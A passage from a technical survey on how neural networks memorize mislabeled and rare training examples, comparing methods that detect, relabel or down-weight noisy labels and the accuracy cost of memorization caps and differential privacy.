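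At intermediate levels of noise, accuracy on correctly labeled test images rose early in training and then fell as the networks fitted the wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy also classified images using the networks' hidden layers instead of their output. One of their classifiers represents each class by the single direction that best summarizes the training images with that label, and assigns a new image to the class with the closest direction. Although this classifier uses the same corrupted labels as the network, in many of the networks its accuracy on the best layers fell less than the network's own and settled at a higher level.

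Averaging explains much of this. With ten equally common classes and 80% random replacement, 28% of the images labeled "cat" are cats and only 8% come from each other class, so the group's average still leans toward cats. A conventional classifier trained on the same layers to fit the corrupted labels usually did worse, and in most cases the accuracy at some layer declined along with the network's. It seems that the last step of fitting each label causes much of the loss in accuracy, while the hidden layers keep information about the classes.

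In many cases they could transfer the gain to the network by replacing its last-layer weights with the class directions, which immediately raised test accuracy. The exception was ResNet-18, the most modern network they tested, where the replacement lowered accuracy at low noise levels. Continued training on the corrupted labels often undid the improvement.

Some of the hidden accuracy doesn't come from training. A related classifier, which uses several directions per class, performed clearly above chance on untrained networks with random weights. In ResNet-18's early layers under heavy noise, it even beat the best accuracy the trained network ever reached. These classifiers therefore partly measure how easy the images are to separate, rather than knowledge that survived the wrong labels. One direction per class also can't easily represent a kiwi that doesn't look like other birds, and Ketha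 and Ramaswamy report average accuracy, so their results don't show how accurate the classifiers are on rare images.

### Memorized exceptions to a shortcut

Memorization can be harmful even when every label is correct. Bayat and colleagues consider photographs of cows and camels in which 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels stand on sand. The background is easier to learn than the animal's shape, so a network learns it first and classifies 90% of the pictures correctly. What it learns next depends on how it handles the other 10%.

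If the pictures have no individual peculiarities, the network can reduce its training error further only by learning the shape, and it ends up classifying nearly all new pictures correctly. If each picture has its own random details, the network can memorize the camels on grass and the cows on sand, which brings the training error to zero without its needing to learn the shape. It then classifies new pictures by their background. It gets about 10% of them wrong if they come from the same source, and half of them wrong if background and animal are unrelated.

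Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with many examples and very weak regularization. The theorem requires the background to match the animal in only slightly more than 50.1% of the training pictures. The background must also be much easier to learn than the random details, which must be numerous enough to differ reliably from one picture to the next.

Feldman's bound is compatible with this result, because it penalizes a model only for leaving labels unfitted, and a model that has learned the camel's shape fits the camels on grass without memorizing them. His basic theoretical model also treats rare kinds as separate from common ones, so they share no pattern that a learner could miss. Camels on grass look like a rare subpopulation worth memorizing only to a learner that classifies by background.

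They tested the idea on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. Under ordinary training, waterbirds on land had higher estimated self-influence than waterbirds on water, which suggests that the network memorized more of them. Accuracy was 97.3% on average but 72.6% on the worst combination of bird and background. Their alternative training method, which gives an example more weight if a model that has not seen it would get it wrong, raised worst-combination accuracy to 88.1% and lowered the average to 90.4%.

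The method assumes that a surprising label is informative. But a model that hadn't trained on a sparrow labeled "fish" would also fail to predict that label, so the same rule would push the network to fit the error. The method helps with a correctly labeled camel on grass, but it would probably do harm on a dataset with many mislabeled pictures.

### Training that makes labels spread

Fitting unusual examples can also reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies networks trained to resist deliberate alterations to images. During training, an adversary changes each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, choosing changes that make the network fail, and the network must still give the recorded label.

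They classed CIFAR-100 training images with memorization scores above 0.15 as atypical, about 40% of the dataset, and those with scores below 0.02 as typical. They then trained one network on the typical images alone and others with some or all of the atypical images added. The results below are for ResNet-18 on typical test images.

| Atypical training images included | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
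|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 52% |
| All | 85% | 44% |

Including the atypical images raised accuracy on atypical test images to nearly 40%, but accuracy on them under attack stayed at about 10% throughout training. Xu and colleagues found no loss on typical images in ordinary training. So the damage came from combining atypical images with a training method that forces the network to give the same label to many altered versions of each image.

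CIFAR-100 contains few wrong labels, so most of the harmful images were probably correctly labeled. Xu and colleagues suggest that these images resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. A network that learns to label similar images as plates will mislabel apples. Their supporting measurement is hard to interpret. They report that the distance between classes shrinks as they add atypical images, but the formula they print measures similarity, so a decrease would mean that the classes move apart. If they are right, a rare correct label can harm neighboring classes in the same way as a wrong one.

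### Rare features in new combinations

In the linear setting of Zhou and colleagues, a model that learns a rare feature from one example also learns the error in that example's label. The error is stored in the feature that makes the example worth memorizing, so it affects every later input with that feature, whereas in benign overfitting it is stored in features that hardly ever appear again. For example, if a misread character makes one recorded sum too large by 5, the model's prediction for every later sum containing that character will also be too large by 5.

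Whether fitting reduces error depends on the noise level $\sigma$. A model that ignores a rare feature with effect $\beta$ makes a squared error of $\beta^2$ whenever the feature appears, and one that fits its only example makes an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. With $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, fitting reduces the error from 1 to 0.25. With $\sigma=2$, it raises the error to 4. If the feature occurs in $m$ training examples, the bound of Zhou and colleagues falls in proportion to $1/m$, so a few more examples lower it considerably. The noisy version of their theorem also requires the frequencies of rare features to fall off faster than the noiseless version requires, so that almost no example contains two rare features.

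In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, the error on rare features was roughly proportional to the noise, as the theorem predicts. The neural network experiments used only correct sums. Zhou and colleagues mention that memorization can hurt when rare examples are mislabeled, but they don't measure the harm.

### What decides the outcome

Four conditions account for most of these differences. Low noise favors fitting, because a recorded label is then the best available evidence even if no similar example supports it. A large number of dimensions lets a model store errors in features that don't recur, but also lets it memorize the exceptions to a shortcut. Correctly labeled neighbors make it possible to infer the right label, although a network that has fitted too many errors may still give the wrong one. A spurious cue that works for most of the data lets a model memorize the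 exceptions instead of learning the real pattern, whether or not any label is wrong.

| Setting | Where the model stores the odd label | Effect on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Many weak random features | Details of one example | Almost none |
| Addition with 80% wrong answers | Neurons that also encode the rule | Poor answers, but a filter can recover the rule |
| Cows and camels | Details of one example | Answers follow the background |
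| Adversarial training | Probably features shared with another class | Errors on ordinary images |
| Rare features in a sum | The rare feature itself | Error wherever the feature returns |

The hedgehog has no correctly labeled neighbors, so only the reliability of its label and the place where the network stores it can limit the damage. But the number of neighbors also depends on what the network has learned. The pairs 3 + 5 and 60 + 61 have nothing in common as inputs, and they become neighbors only in a network that has learned to group pairs by remainder. Similarly, a network that has learned what distinguishes mammals from birds may have hundreds of neighbors for a hedgehog. The network that memorized the camels on grass never learned the feature that would have given them neighbors.

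## Signals that might tell a wrong label from a rare correct one

Feldman's argument assumes that the labels of different kinds of animal are unrelated and that the errors are random. Every singleton's label is then equally reliable, so no score calculated from the training set can rank the singletons by reliability. He did not prove that wrong labels and rare correct ones look alike in real data.

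A hedgehog looks more like other mammals than like most birds, so a learner that uses similarity between photographs will give the wrong label "bird" on a hedgehog a smaller margin than the correct label "bird" on a kiwi.

Evidence about whether an unusual label is correct can come from similar examples, other annotators or other data. Much of the research looks instead at training behavior, such as how quickly a network fits each example. But training behavior depends only on the training set, the network's design and some random numbers, so it contains no evidence about a label beyond what is in the data and in which inputs the design treats as similar. Training signals should therefore expose a wrong label that has correctly labeled neighbors, but do badly on one that has none.

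### Loss and learning speed

A network's loss on an example is high when the network gives the recorded label a low probability. Early in training, networks mostly learn patterns that many examples share, so a sparrow labeled "fish" tends to have a high loss until the network memorizes it.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured when small fully connected networks fit wrong labels. They replaced 20 to 80% of the labels in MNIST with random wrong ones and trained for 200 epochs (passes over the data). With 40% of the labels wrong, the networks gave the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabeled images after five epochs. The networks had fitted a tenth of the wrong labels by about epoch 12 and half by about epoch 20. Test accuracy peaked at 96.5% around epoch 5 and ended at 65.9%.

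The average loss over the first few epochs therefore detects wrong labels very well in this setting. The table gives its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Labels replaced | Loss averaged over 10 epochs | Loss averaged over 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 40% | 0.999 | 0.990 |
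| 60% | 0.997 | 0.934 |
| 80% | 0.977 | 0.722 |

The 50-epoch figures are lower because by then the networks have fitted many of the wrong labels, which no longer have a high loss.

These results don't show that loss can separate errors from rare correct examples. MNIST has thousands of similar images of each digit, so nearly every wrong label has correctly labeled neighbors. The AUROC can also be high even if the detector fails on every rare correct example. With 20% noise, 48,000 labels are correct. If 480 of them were on rare images, and the detector ranked all 480 as more suspicious than every wrong label, the AUROC could still be 0.99.

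Loss also works less well when the errors follow a pattern. In another experiment, Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of the labels to the next digit up, so every mislabeled 3 was labeled 4. After one epoch, the networks gave the wrong recorded label for 21% of the mislabeled images. They predicted the next digit for part of each class, at nearly the same rate whether or not the label had been changed, so they hadn't memorized the mislabeled images. An annotator who habitually calls malamutes huskies produces this kind of error, and a network can learn it as early as it learns a correct pattern.

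Learning speed is closely related to loss. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, measured learning speed by the epoch after which the network always gave an example's recorded label. This measure detected wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.973 on MNIST, but only 0.740 on CIFAR-10 and 0.700 on CIFAR-100. Many correctly labeled photographs in the CIFAR datasets took as long to learn as the mislabeled ones. Learning time also rose strongly with rarity, so a cutoff would discard many of the examples worth memorizing. Wrong labels don't always take longer to learn, since the networks in Liu and Lu's arithmetic study fitted noisy labels faster than clean ones.

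### Memorization, consistency and curvature

A consistency score is roughly the probability that a model trained without an example would predict that example's label, averaged over training sets of different sizes. For a network that fits every training label, the consistency score contains nearly the same information as the memorization score, so it cannot separate wrong labels from rare correct ones either.

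A better clue is the label that models trained without an example predict instead of the given one. Suppose that 85% of these models classify the hedgehog as a mammal, while their predictions for the kiwi are scattered over five classes. Only the hedgehog's label then conflicts with a clear alternative.

This clue is only as reliable as the models' predictions. A network that classifies by background will confidently label a camel on grass a cow, and a detector that relies on that network would discard the examples to which Bayat and colleagues give extra weight.

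Loss curvature measures how sharply the loss on an example changes when the input changes slightly. If a network fits the label "fish" on one sparrow and "bird" on all the sparrows around it, its answer has to switch within a short distance, which makes the curvature high. But a network that fits one kiwi among pictures from other classes needs the same abrupt switch, so curvature should be high there too. Such measures are attractive because they need no retraining. Usynin and colleagues point out that many scores that take little compute use the gradient of the loss on individual examples, and that none of them estimates self-influence directly. So at best they are substitutes for self-influence that take less compute, and self-influence does not separate wrong labels from rare correct ones.

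### Help for other examples

Cross-influence comes closest of the training-based signals to separating wrong labels from rare correct ones, because a correct label on a rare example should help the model with later examples of the same kind, and a wrong label should hurt it.

A held-out example of a rare kind can be hard to find. Suppose kiwis make up one in 50,000 new pictures, and 10,000 correctly labeled pictures are available for testing. The chance that at least one of them shows a kiwi is about 18%. About 82% of kinds this rare will be missing from the test pictures, so their cross-influence will be near zero even when their labels are right and useful.

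In Feldman and Zhang's CIFAR-100 results, a rule that accepted the labels of memorized images only when those images were shown to help the model classify a test image would reject about 95% of the memorized images, although annotators had labeled most of the rejected images correctly.

A larger held-out set helps, but it would need about 150,000 pictures, three times as many as the training set, to have a 95% chance of including a kiwi. That many correctly labeled pictures would be better used for training. The held-out labels also have to be correct. If an annotator labeled two malamutes as huskies, and one ended up in the training set and the other in the held-out set, the held-out error would make the training error look correct.

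Wrong labels may be easier to detect by how much they harm predictions on other examples. But measuring that harm also requires a similar held-out example, such as another hedgehog if the mislabeled image shows a hedgehog, and the published influence tables leave out influences between classes.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. Influence functions avoid the thousands of training runs, but Usynin and colleagues report that the functions' values correlate poorly with the results of removing examples and retraining, and apparently even more poorly as networks get larger and deeper. They recommend retraining when enough computing power is available.

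### Forgetting during a second round of training

Maini and colleagues proposed a signal that works without a clean held-out set. They divide the training data at random into two equal halves, and proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on the first half until it fits every label.
2. Continue training the same network on the second half only.
3. After each epoch, check whether the network still gives each example from the first half its recorded label.

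An example's second-split forgetting time is the epoch after which the network never again predicts the example's recorded label. Some examples are never forgotten.

Suppose the sparrow labeled "fish" is in the first half. The second half contains about a hundred other sparrows, nearly all labeled "bird". Training on them pushes the network's answer for the mislabeled sparrow toward "bird", so the network soon forgets "fish". If the kiwi is in the first half, the second half contains nothing like it, so further training has little systematic effect on the network's answer for it.

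Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-class linear model with far more dimensions than examples, trained on one half of the data and then on the other. Each group of examples has its own direction, unrelated to those of the other groups. A mislabeled example from a common group shares its direction with many examples in the second half, so its prediction moves steadily toward the correct label. A rare example shares its direction with none of them, so its prediction only drifts at random. At some intermediate time, the model has therefore forgotten the wrong label but still remembers the rare example's correct one. This separation is temporary, because with unlimited training on the second half, the first half stops affecting the predictions and the model gets the rare example right only about half the time.

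The experiments tested the measure on three kinds of hard example. Most used ResNet-9, a small image network, and gave a random wrong label to 10% of the examples in each half.

On CIFAR-10, the network learned many mislabeled and many correctly labeled images at the same time. During the second round of training, it quickly forgot the mislabeled images but never forgot a large share of the correctly labeled ones.

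*Complex examples.* One experiment merged MNIST with CIFAR-10, so that a single network had to learn both simple digits and much harder photographs. Many correctly labeled photographs took as long to learn as mislabeled images did, but forgetting time separated the two groups well.

One experiment on rare examples grouped CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images, and averaged the results over 20 random versions of the dataset. Learning time depended strongly on subclass size, but forgetting time hardly did, so a cutoff on forgetting time would not single out the rare subclasses.

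The table gives the AUROC for detecting random wrong labels. Imagenette is a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and EMNIST extends MNIST to handwritten letters. "Epochs fitted" counts how often the network gave the recorded label during the first round.

| Dataset | Learning time | Epochs fitted | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
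| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| EMNIST | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.997 |

The results Maini and colleagues report don't quite support their statement that forgetting time outperforms the alternatives on every dataset. The simple count of epochs did better on CIFAR-100 and marginally better on the two handwriting datasets. The combined score gave the strongest results, though it did worst on CIFAR-100, which has the most classes and few images in each.

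The method also worked on text. They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on one half of a set of film reviews and then on the other. All ten reviews they list as forgotten by the third epoch have wrong labels. For example, "Lacks depth" is labeled "positive". Among the most memorized reviews in Zheng and Jiang's study, a much smaller share had wrong labels.

The evidence doesn't cover singletons like the hedgehog. In both the theorem and the synthetic data, wrong labels occur only in common groups. In the test on rare subclasses, the smallest had 32 images, so about 16 were in each half and the second round of training kept reinforcing what the first had taught. The second half contains neither a hedgehog nor a kiwi, so nothing in the mechanism would make a network forget the hedgehog's label faster than the kiwi's. The method should distinguish a wrong label on a common kind from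 a right label on a rare kind, but it has no obvious way to tell whether a label on a rare kind is wrong or right.

The share of wrong labels that second-split forgetting can expose depends on where the errors are. If labels are replaced at random, most of the wrong ones in the Zipf example have neighbors, and second-split forgetting could expose many of them. If annotators make most of their mistakes on unusual pictures, as Feldman expects, it would miss a larger share of the errors.

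The signal also picks up correct examples that contradict a shortcut. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, it quickly forgot horses against a blue sky and airplanes on green backgrounds. They present this as a way to discover that the network relies on the background, and it is good for that purpose. But deleting these quickly forgotten examples as wrong labels would remove the pictures most likely to teach the network what a horse looks like.

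Finally, the measure depends on the learning rate in the second round. At a very low rate, a large network can learn the second half without forgetting anything, and at a very high one, the network forgets everything. With ordinary settings the measure was fairly stable. Forgetting times had a correlation of 0.81 across random seeds, compared with 0.52 for learning times. Across network designs, the correlation for forgetting times was 0.63.

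### Second opinions

A second person's label for the picture provides new evidence, even for a singleton. In the ten-class example with 10% random replacement, if a second annotator with the same error rate, working independently, also answers "bird", the probability that the label is right rises from 0.91 to about 0.999. If the second answer is "mammal", the probability falls to 0.48.

A second label for each of 1,000 singletons would agree with the first in about 830 cases and disagree in about 170. Adding a third label to each disagreement would bring the number with a correct majority to about 977, compared with 910 correct at the start, and the whole process would use 1,170 extra labels. None of the signals calculated from training could match that improvement on singletons under random noise.

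Agreement between annotators is stronger evidence for a label when their errors are independent. Two annotators who have never heard of malamutes will both label a malamute a husky, which makes the wrong label look more reliable. People probably share mistakes most often on unusual pictures, so an expert is more useful there than a second volunteer.

A pretrained model can act as a cheap second annotator. CLIP, for instance, learned from captioned pictures and can estimate how well a photograph matches each class name without using the dataset's labels. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP this way on datasets with noisy labels and very uneven class sizes. CLIP is only 64.4% accurate on the CIFAR-100 test set.

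An annotator this weak is useful only when many of the recorded labels are wrong. Suppose CLIP's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. If 10% of the recorded labels are wrong, the recorded label is right in about 76% of the cases where CLIP disagrees with it. If 50% are wrong, the recorded label is right in only about 26% of those cases, and CLIP is right in about 48%.

This fits how they apply it. For each small batch of training images, they measure how often CLIP agrees with the recorded labels and train partly toward CLIP's predictions only if agreement is low. This decision depends on the whole batch, so it responds to the general level of noise and doesn't identify which labels are wrong. It would treat the kiwi and the hedgehog alike in the same batch, although CLIP's prediction for each picture could still move the network toward the right answer.

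### Noisy labels in rare classes

Research on noisy long-tailed data mostly studies rare classes, such as a category with 50 pictures when others have 500, rather than rare subpopulations inside a large class. Its results are therefore only indirect evidence about singletons, but they show whether a method that removes errors also removes rare knowledge.

A common approach is to look for outliers. *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-Center Loss* (2023) warns that this will probably mark a black swan as noise and may accept a white rooster, presumably one labeled "swan". The paper's method marks an example as noise only if it lies in a sparse region and also either belongs to a very small cluster or sits far from the center of its cluster. This protects some unusual examples, but the only kiwi in a dataset would meet both conditions and be marked as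 noise even if its label were correct.

*Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* attributes the difficulty of spotting wrong labels in small classes to class imbalance. Its method samples the data with the original imbalance, with equal classes and with the imbalance reversed, and trains a classifier to work under all three. The aim is to detect wrong labels without treating rarity as a sign of error.

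*CARE* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest separate figures for rare classes. Li, Ling and colleagues made a version of CIFAR-100 in which the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest, corrupted half of the labels, and fine-tuned CLIP on several corrected versions of them. Two of the corrections use different settings of Robust Logit Adjustment, a 2025 method that applies the same rule to every class.

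| Training labels | Labels still wrong | Accuracy, common classes | Accuracy, medium classes | Accuracy, rare classes | Accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0% | 86.2 | 84.9 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| Noisy labels | 50% | 79.6 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| 2025 method, first setting | 24% | 80.6 | 79.7 | 78.2 | 79.6 |
| 2025 method, second setting | 25% | 77.0 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| CARE | 28% | 81.4 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

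Halving the number of wrong labels with the 2025 method did not improve overall accuracy in one setting and lowered it by 2.7 points in the other. Accuracy on the rare classes fell in both. CARE left more wrong labels but had the highest accuracy in every group. Li, Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to how such systems use class counts to boost rare classes, which amplifies the effect of errors that remain in those classes or distort their counts.

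CARE combines the recorded label with CLIP's match to the class names and the predictions of the image classifier being trained. It considers only each model's top few guesses, and fewer for rare classes, so assigning an image to a rare class takes stronger agreement. This recovers 1.4 of the 4.1 points that rare classes lost to noise. A theorem in the paper supports the use of agreement, but it assumes that the two models err independently and that each gives the true class the highest confidence on average. Both models derive from CLIP, so their independence is doubtful, and the confidence assumption is least plausible for unusual pictures.

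The result is still encouraging because it shows that a correction method can reduce noise and improve results on the rare classes at the same time. The method uses outside knowledge from CLIP, which was trained on a very large number of captioned pictures, probably including many examples of the rare CIFAR-100 classes.

### Why a good detector can discard half good data

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 hard examples, of which 1,000 are mislabeled and 9,000 are rare but correct. A detector that flags 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones will flag 900 of each, so a flagged example is as likely to be correct as mislabeled.

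Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 900 of each, because correct labels are nine times as common. A flag therefore raises the odds that a label is wrong from 1:9 to 1:1. If only 200 labels were wrong, the same detector would flag 180 wrong labels and 980 correct ones. A stricter cutoff flags fewer correct labels but misses more errors. If it flagged half of the 1,000 wrong labels and 1% of the 9,000 correct ones, it would flag 500 errors and 90 correct labels.

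The AUROC values in this section are for whole datasets, where most correct labels are on easy examples. A detector that flags 10% of all correct labels may flag far more than 10% of the rare ones. In the worst case, almost all the correct labels it flags are on rare examples.

### Discarding, down-weighting and relabeling

What happens after an example is flagged matters as much as the detector. Suppose that each of the 1,800 flagged examples is the only one of its kind, that there are ten classes, and that the model has to classify one new example of each kind.

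| What the learner does with the flagged labels | Right answers out of 1,800 |
|---|---|
| Keeps them | 900 |
| Discards them and guesses | about 180 |
| Replaces each with another label, which is right for 80% of the wrong ones | 720 |
| Asks an expert who is right 95% of the time | 1,710 |

*Discarding* is the worst choice here if the model must always answer, because it leaves the model with no labels for 1,800 kinds of example. If the model can decline to answer, discarding becomes the best automatic choice. Declining on all 1,800 kinds at a penalty of 0.05 each gives a total penalty of 90, while keeping the labels leads to 900 mistakes. Discarding is also safe for a flagged example with many neighbors, because the model can learn the right label from them.

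In experiments by Maini and colleagues, whether discarding images helped depended on the signal used to choose them. On CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, removing the most quickly forgotten images improved test accuracy. With no added noise, doing so hurt less than removing random images. Removing the images that the network learned last lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. Maini and colleagues conclude that late-learned examples are often important, including rare examples that the network memorizes. Removing quickly forgotten images from a training set of generated images also raised accuracy by up to 10 points, but there the second round of training used real, clean images.

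*Down-weighting* keeps an example but makes it count for less in training. This can help with rare data. If a sparrow labeled "fish" has a small weight, the other sparrows outweigh it, while a kiwi with the same weight is still the only evidence about kiwis, so the network can learn from it. But if the only hedgehog is mislabeled, the network learns its wrong label for the same reason. A network that can fit every label will eventually fit any example with a positive weight, so down-weighting mostly delays the fit unless something else limits training.

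*Relabeling* replaces a suspicious label, usually with the model's own prediction. In the example, a replacement that always differs from the recorded label makes the 900 correct labels wrong. Even if it corrected all 900 errors, it would leave as many wrong labels as keeping every label. If the replacement is right for a share $r$ of the wrong labels, relabeling beats keeping the labels only when more than $1/(1+r)$ of the flagged labels are wrong, which is 56% for $r=0.8$.

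A model's prediction can also contain the label error it is supposed to correct. In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, Fan and Li (2026) studied methods that train toward a mixture of the recorded label and the model's prediction. Most of these methods use a single score for how clean the label is, so a label that looks 20% reliable automatically gives the prediction a weight of 80%. But the prediction comes from a network trained on the same noisy labels. They tested this on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators got about 40% of the labels wrong. For the images whose labels seemed cleanest, the network's prediction matched the recorded label 99.7% of the time but was correct only 74.7% of the time.

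Their method, TRACE, scores the two sources separately. If $s_{\text{label}}$ is the reliability of the recorded label and $s_{\text{pred}}$ that of the prediction, the weights are

$$a=s_{\text{label}},\qquad b=(1-s_{\text{label}})\,s_{\text{pred}}.$$

TRACE combines relabeling with down-weighting. Its score for the recorded label combines the label's loss, the agreement of two networks, and how much the image's nearest neighbors change between a network's early and later layers. The prediction's score is its confidence. If the label scores 0.2 and the prediction 0.3, the label gets a weight of 0.2 and the prediction 0.24. The example then counts for less than half as much as a fully trusted one, because both scores are low.

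Similarity between images is better evidence of a wrong label in early layers than in late ones. On CIFAR-10 with half of the labels replaced, 29% of the mislabeled images were closer to the average of their wrong class than to that of their true class in the first block of layers, compared with 99.7% in the last block. By the last block, the network has rearranged its representation to fit the errors, so similarity there is no longer independent evidence of whether a label is correct.

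Adding TRACE to four existing methods raised their accuracy by an average of 0.6 to 1.2 points on artificial noise and by about half a point on human errors. On CIFAR-100 with half the labels replaced at random, the predictions used to replace suspicious labels that were actually wrong rose in accuracy from 72.9% to 84.7%. On CIFAR-100N, where people made the mistakes, the same measure rose only from 59.7% to 60.4%. These are averages over whole datasets, so a loss on rare kinds of image would barely change them.

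Fan and Li note that atypical images of a class can change neighbors between layers even when their labels are correct, so they use the change only to adjust the loss-based score. The confidence check also protects the kiwi if the network's prediction has low confidence, but not if the network predicts "mammal" with 90% confidence. With a label score of 0.2, the weights are 0.2 for "bird" and 0.72 for "mammal", and the training target becomes 78% "mammal".

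The expert in the table does best because their answer does not depend on the noisy data. Experts are expensive, so it makes sense to use the automatic signals to choose which labels an expert checks. In the example, an expert who checked only the 1,800 flagged labels out of 10,000 would see 900 of the 1,000 errors and would keep most of the correct labels that had been flagged.

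## What is lost when training limits memorization

A training method can limit how much the model depends on any single example, instead of looking for suspicious labels. The kiwi and the mislabeled hedgehog have the same memorization score, so a limit on the score weakens the influence of both labels equally. The limit can still improve accuracy if most wrong labels are on common kinds of animal, where the model can learn the right answer from the other examples.

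### The price of a cap

Feldman calls an algorithm $\gamma$-memorization limited if no example in any training set can have a memorization score above $\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the rest of the data leave ten classes equally likely for the kiwi. A model trained without the kiwi labels it correctly 10% of the time on average. Adding the kiwi to the training set raises that probability by at most 0.5, to 0.6, so the model fails to fit the label at least 40% of the time.

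Corollary 4.6 puts this failure rate into Theorem 2.4, the bound for noisy labels. For every $\gamma$-memorization limited algorithm,

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{optimal error}+\tau_1\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\ \text{singleton}}\mathrm{conf}(i)\,\big(1-p_i-\gamma\big)\Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the likeliest label for example $i$ given all the other examples, and the expectation is over training sets. If the other data make a label 95% certain, the last factor is negative, and the cap need not cost anything for that example.

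If random draws replace 10% of the labels on 1,000 singletons with ten classes, as in the earlier example, a learner that fits every label without a cap gets 910 right. With a cap of 0.5, it can fit about 546 of the correct labels and 54 of the wrong ones. The cap prevents it from fitting the other 364 correct labels and 36 wrong ones. Guessing on the labels it did not fit brings its total to about 550 right answers.

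A cap can help with the sparrow labeled "fish", because it makes the wrong label harder to fit and the model can still learn "bird" from the other 199 sparrows. The corollary leaves out this benefit because it compares the capped algorithm with the best possible one, which would ignore the wrong label anyway. Real networks usually fit the wrong label, so a cap can make a real network more accurate even though the cap prevents it from reaching the optimum.

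Feldman notes that limiting the effect of any one example also helps protect a model against poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad training data, and against attempts to find out whether a particular record was in the training set.

### Why smaller groups lose more

Feldman calculates how much worse a model does when memorization is capped at 0.5, assuming ten classes, correct labels and Zipf frequencies. The singleton counts below follow from the same frequencies.

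| Subpopulations | Training examples | Singletons | Optimal error | Error added by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | about 1,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | about 1,260 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | about 6,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

Suppose a collection contains 50,000 photographs from one continent and 10,000 from another, and each continent has 5,000 kinds of animal of its own. The cap reduces accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group, as the first two rows of the table show. The smaller group has more singletons despite having a fifth as many photographs. Each of its singletons also represents a larger share of the group's new pictures, on average about 0.007% compared with 0.0036% for the larger group. A more varied group can lose more accuracy for the same reason, as in the last row.

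Overall accuracy hides most of this difference. Averaged over both continents, the cap adds 1.8 points of error, which is close to the larger group's loss. (In relative terms the larger group is worse off, since its error nearly doubles while the smaller group's rises by about a third.)

Feldman suggests setting a different limit for each group. By his formula, the smaller group would need a limit of about 0.73 to lose only 1.5 points. This assumes the designer knows each example's group. The looser limit also lets the model fit more of that group's wrong labels and gives its members less privacy.

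### Differential privacy

Differential privacy guarantees that changing one training record changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. This limits memorization because it prevents a model's answer on an example from depending heavily on that example's own label.

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a tighter cap. With ten equally likely classes and negligible $\delta$, Feldman's Theorem 4.8 implies that a private model fits a singleton's label with probability at most $0.1e^\varepsilon$. This bound is 0.27 at $\varepsilon=1$ and 0.6 at $\varepsilon\approx1.8$, where it matches a cap of 0.5 on the memorization score. The bound exceeds 1, and so no longer limits the model, above $\varepsilon\approx2.3$ with ten classes and above $\varepsilon\approx6.9$ with 1,000. For a kind with two training examples, the effective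 $\varepsilon$ doubles, so with ten classes and $\varepsilon=1$ the model can give their label with probability up to 0.74. With three examples, the bound exceeds 1.

At $\varepsilon=1$, the same calculation gives a loss of at least 2.7 points for the larger continent and 6.4 for the smaller one.

Most private training uses DP-SGD. At each step, it computes every example's gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that example. It then clips the gradients, shortening any that exceed a fixed length, and adds random noise to the update. Clipping prevents one example from having a large effect, and the noise hides whatever effect remains.

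Private training has consistently reduced accuracy. Feldman cites 2017 results by Papernot and colleagues, in which training the same models with privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. He expected better techniques to close some of the gap, and argued that long-tailed data make the rest unavoidable.

Much of the gap remains for networks that train only on private data. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) compares its method on CIFAR-10 with the best DP-SGD results from a 2022 paper. At $\varepsilon=1$, DP-SGD reaches 56.4% accuracy, while the same type of network exceeds 95% without privacy. The new method reaches 82.96%, but it protects only the images, not the labels. Theorem 4.8 concerns the privacy of labels, so this improvement doesn't conflict with it.

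The long tail probably explains only a small part of the 39-point gap. In the Zipf example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 pictures, the bound at $\varepsilon=1$ gives a loss of about 6 points. Subpopulations with two examples add to this loss, but clipping and noise most likely also stop the network from learning many ordinary patterns.

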